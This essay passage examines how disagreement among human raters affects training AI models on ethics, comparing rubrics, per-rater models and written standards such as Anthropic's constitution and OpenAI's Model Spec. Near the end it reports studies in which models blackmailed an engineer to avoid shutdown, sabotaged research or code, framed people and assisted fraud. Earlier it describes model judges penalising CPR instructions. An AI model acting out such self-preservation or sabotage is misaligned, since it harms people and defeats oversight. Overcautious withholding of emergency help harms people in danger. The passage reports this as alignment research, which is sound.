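Predicting individuals fairly well may not be enough to predict where they will disagree. Homayounirad and colleagues also modelled their four annotators separately and counted a case as disputed when the predictions differed. This gave F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing. One reason may be that the errors add up. If each of four predictions has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, all four will be right only 41 percent of the time. The comparison with the direct method was not quite fair, because the researchers could balance the training data only for that method.

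A model of this kind could learn from a rater's other answers that she objects even to kind lies, and predict that she would tell the daughter not to promise. It could predict the opposite for another rater, and both predictions could be right. But this takes a lot of data from each person. Ren and colleagues' annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, and few moral philosophers would label that many examples. The model also has no weights for a user who has never labelled anything.

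### Grading the reasoning and leaving the verdict open

The third method avoids asking raters for a verdict. Instead, the developer rewards the model for meeting the criteria in a rubric. For the farmer's daughter, the criteria might be that the answer

- recognises that the promise would be a lie
- considers what the promise would mean to her father
- asks whether anyone else would rely on it, such as a brother who expects to farm the land
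- looks for something true that she could say to comfort him
- reaches a conclusion that follows from its reasons.

An answer in favour of promising and an answer against it could both meet all five. The 60 and the 40 could also agree on the marks, as the experts who graded answers for *MOREBENCH* mostly did. If those experts disagreed only through random mistakes, training on their marks would need about 1.3 times as much data as training on perfect labels, compared with 25 times for verdicts that split 60 to 40.

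The main objection is that a rubric can reward listing considerations instead of exercising judgment. Four of the five criteria above concern whether the answer mentions or looks for something, so a model could meet them with four sentences that would fit almost any deathbed promise, and then add a conclusion. Under Zhu and Lazar's rewritten rubrics, a very small model scored nearly as well as a leading one, which suggests that the risk is real. Training would make it worse, because giving a model points for each consideration encourages it to include as many as it can, whereas a wise friend might mention only the one that matters.

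Developers can reduce the problem by adding criteria for how considerations bear on each other, or by penalizing irrelevant points. But deciding that the father's comfort matters more than the lie, or that the brother is irrelevant, is close to giving a verdict. The more marks a rubric gives for judgment, the more likely raters on either side of the 60–40 split are to disagree over them.

### Writing the standard first

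In the fourth method, the developer writes down how the model should behave, and raters judge whether an answer complies with that document rather than whether it is right. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In Anthropic's original method, a model criticised its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and those judgments supplied the reward.

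OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 has a rule that might apply to the farmer's daughter's question. On moral questions, the model should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a side, but it should take a side on fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery. All 100 raters could agree that "Yes, promise him" breaks this rule, whatever they think of the promise, and the model would then learn neither the majority's answer nor the minority's. But the raters might also disagree about whether the rule applies, because the daughter is asking for personal advice, while OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal.

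Recent studies have found a good deal of disagreement of this second kind. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the full Model Spec and had them judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models to requests that forced a choice between two values. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Lay raters reached a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36 on DailyDilemmas with no written standard, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

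The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the document. In one case, a parent who objected to evolution and climate change asked for a homeschool science curriculum without them, and the answer left them out. One judge, o3, found no false statements in the answer and passed it. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, decided that omitting two well-established theories violated the rule on factual accuracy. No judge was consistently strict or lenient, so adjusting for how strict each judge was would not have resolved the disagreement.

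The judges in that study were all models. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had three people judge whether 60 answers complied with particular statements from the Model Spec. Kappa for the three pairs of raters was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute the low values to the high share of compliant answers, which lowers kappa. But a kappa near zero also means that when one rater objected to an answer, the other was hardly more likely than usual to object to it. With only 60 answers and few violations, the estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that a written standard makes people agree.

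A document can settle questions that it clearly covers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model that could consult a constitution matched the test's set answers on 98.3 percent of 240 questions. The study has no figure for agreement between people, because no two reviewers judged the same question. OpenAI has found that its own document, the Model Spec, is often not enough by itself. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) added a short rubric to each of 596 test prompts, explaining what compliance means in that case. In theory the Model Spec should have been sufficient, but the rubrics made the automated grading more accurate.

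### Agreement by decree

Rewording a rule can greatly increase agreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five language models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

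They then chose five rules that were especially open to interpretation and had a model reword them. To measure disagreement, they told a single model to read each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as narrowly or broadly. The table lists the rules in shortened form, with the average entropy of the 12 judgments. Entropy is 0 when the judgments are unanimous, 0.41 when one of the 12 differs, and 1 when they split evenly.

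| Original rule | Reworded rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
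| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of seven human reviewers thought these versions did not substantially change the rules' meaning. But the first three rules now require less. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with torture. Judges can reasonably differ about whether a soup recipe "opposes" torture, but it obviously doesn't promote it. A developer who saw only the entropy would think the judges understood the rule better, when the new rule may have just removed the hard question.

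Raters can also agree on a bad result because the rule requires it. One statement in the Model Spec requires the model to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues tested it with a scenario in which a user's friend was unconscious beside a pool and an ambulance was on the way. Three models explained how to perform CPR, and all three model judges marked every answer as a violation because the instructions were too detailed and the disclaimers too weak. A model trained on those judgments would learn to withhold instructions that might save the friend's life.

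Sentencing guidelines raised the same objection, since judges agreed more once Congress had limited their choices, whether or not the limits were right. OpenAI deliberately limits its models' choices too. It wants them to follow the Model Spec and the instructions it permits, even where some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. A company may reasonably prefer a predictable model to one that acts on its own view of what is good. But the raters' agreement is then evidence that the rule is clear, and it gives the 40 who would refuse the promise no further reason to accept the rule.

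One advantage of a written standard over a majority label is that the 40 can see which rule went against them and argue for a different one. They can't do that when the developer just discards their labels. But He et al. point out that a legal system also has courts of appeal, precedents and records of why lawmakers chose their words, and that AI training has nothing comparable. Writing the rules together doesn't remove the disagreement either. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

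### Does agreement predict what a model learns?

Disagreement among raters limits how closely a model can match them, but a model can match the average of many raters more closely than it can match a single rater. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, two poets' ratings correlated at about 0.33 on average. A model that had perfectly learned everything the poets' ratings had in common would correlate at only about 0.57 (the square root of 0.33) with a single poet, but at about 0.91 with the average of all ten.

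A close match to the raters' average doesn't show that a model has learned the right standard. If a model learned what the student raters had in common, its ratings could correlate at about 0.97 with the average of all the students, but at only about 0.2 with the average of the poets who rated the same poems.

Models can also come close to experts' literary preferences without training on those experts' ratings. Sawicki and colleagues did not train Claude 3 Opus to judge poems, but its ranking closely followed where the poems had been published. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the works of individual authors, not on readers' votes, and professional writers then preferred its passages to human imitations slightly more often than not. In both studies, the researchers used the experts' agreement only to help measure success.

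*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, gives more direct evidence about ethics. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, in which an AI agent could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

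| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

All the examples in the second and third rows had the same verdict, because the researchers removed any in which the AI misbehaved. The labels therefore agreed perfectly, both within each dataset and between the two. Yet training on one dataset cut misbehaviour by about a third, while training on the other cut it by more than four-fifths. So agreement on verdicts did not predict how much the model learned, and the explanations in the answers apparently made much of the difference. To get the better answers, the researchers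 gave a model instructions about ethics and transparency while it wrote them, then deleted the instructions before training. Those instructions may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to the explanations.

The last row is the most surprising. In those examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice but took no action. The test put the model itself in such a dilemma, with tools it could use to do harm. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

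Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. Training directly on situations like the test lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had used the direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

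The advice depended heavily on a written standard. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. In a separate experiment that used no rater labels, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

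These results support training on reasons and principles, but they don't show that disagreement between raters is harmless. All the advice followed one constitution, so the model never had to learn from two opposed standards. To test whether disagreement does harm, researchers could have the 60 and the 40 each write advice for the farmer's daughter and for many people like her. They would then train one model on each group's advice and a third on both, and compare how the three behave in other situations. If the third did as well as the others on blackmail and sabotage, disagreement about hard cases would be a much weaker objection to training on ethics.

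The test also measured behaviour such as blackmailing an engineer, which nearly all raters would condemn, even if they disagree about a deathbed promise. Training on good advice about ambiguous cases made the model behave better in clear ones, which is valuable, but the test didn't measure how well the model handles ambiguous cases.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Anthropic ran most of the experiments on two of its own older models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four further kinds of failure in the industry's frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model that has stopped blackmailing people in one set of stories may still misbehave in ways its developer didn't think to test.

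### A model of everyone's views still has to act

Even a model that could predict every rater's answer would still have to choose one to give the daughter. If it always gives the majority's answer, "yes", it will agree with 60 percent of people. If it instead reflects the split by answering "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, it will agree with a randomly chosen person only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It will also sometimes give different advice to two daughters in the same position, for no reason either could accept.

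A model that has learned individual standards could give each user the answer that fits that user's values. This would please nearly everyone, and it may be the best policy for a choice that affects only the user. But the daughter may have asked because she wanted an opinion other than her own. Her father, whom she would be deceiving, also has a stake in the answer, and the model would be following her standard, not his.

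The split doesn't show how strongly people feel either. The 60 might think the promise is slightly better than the alternative, while the 40 think it is a serious betrayal. If each objection counted three times as much as each vote in favour, the 40 would outweigh the 60 by 120 to 60. Raters could report how strongly they feel, but the developer would still have to decide how to compare one person's "serious betrayal" with another's "slightly better". That is also a moral question, and raters would probably disagree about it.

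The model can often avoid choosing by explaining both sides, as the Model Spec recommends. This works when a user wants advice, but not when an AI agent has to act. Suppose the father makes his request in a letter and the daughter tells her AI agent to decide how to answer. The reply will either contain the promise or not. If the agent refuses to write, the father still doesn't get his promise, which is the result the 40 wanted.
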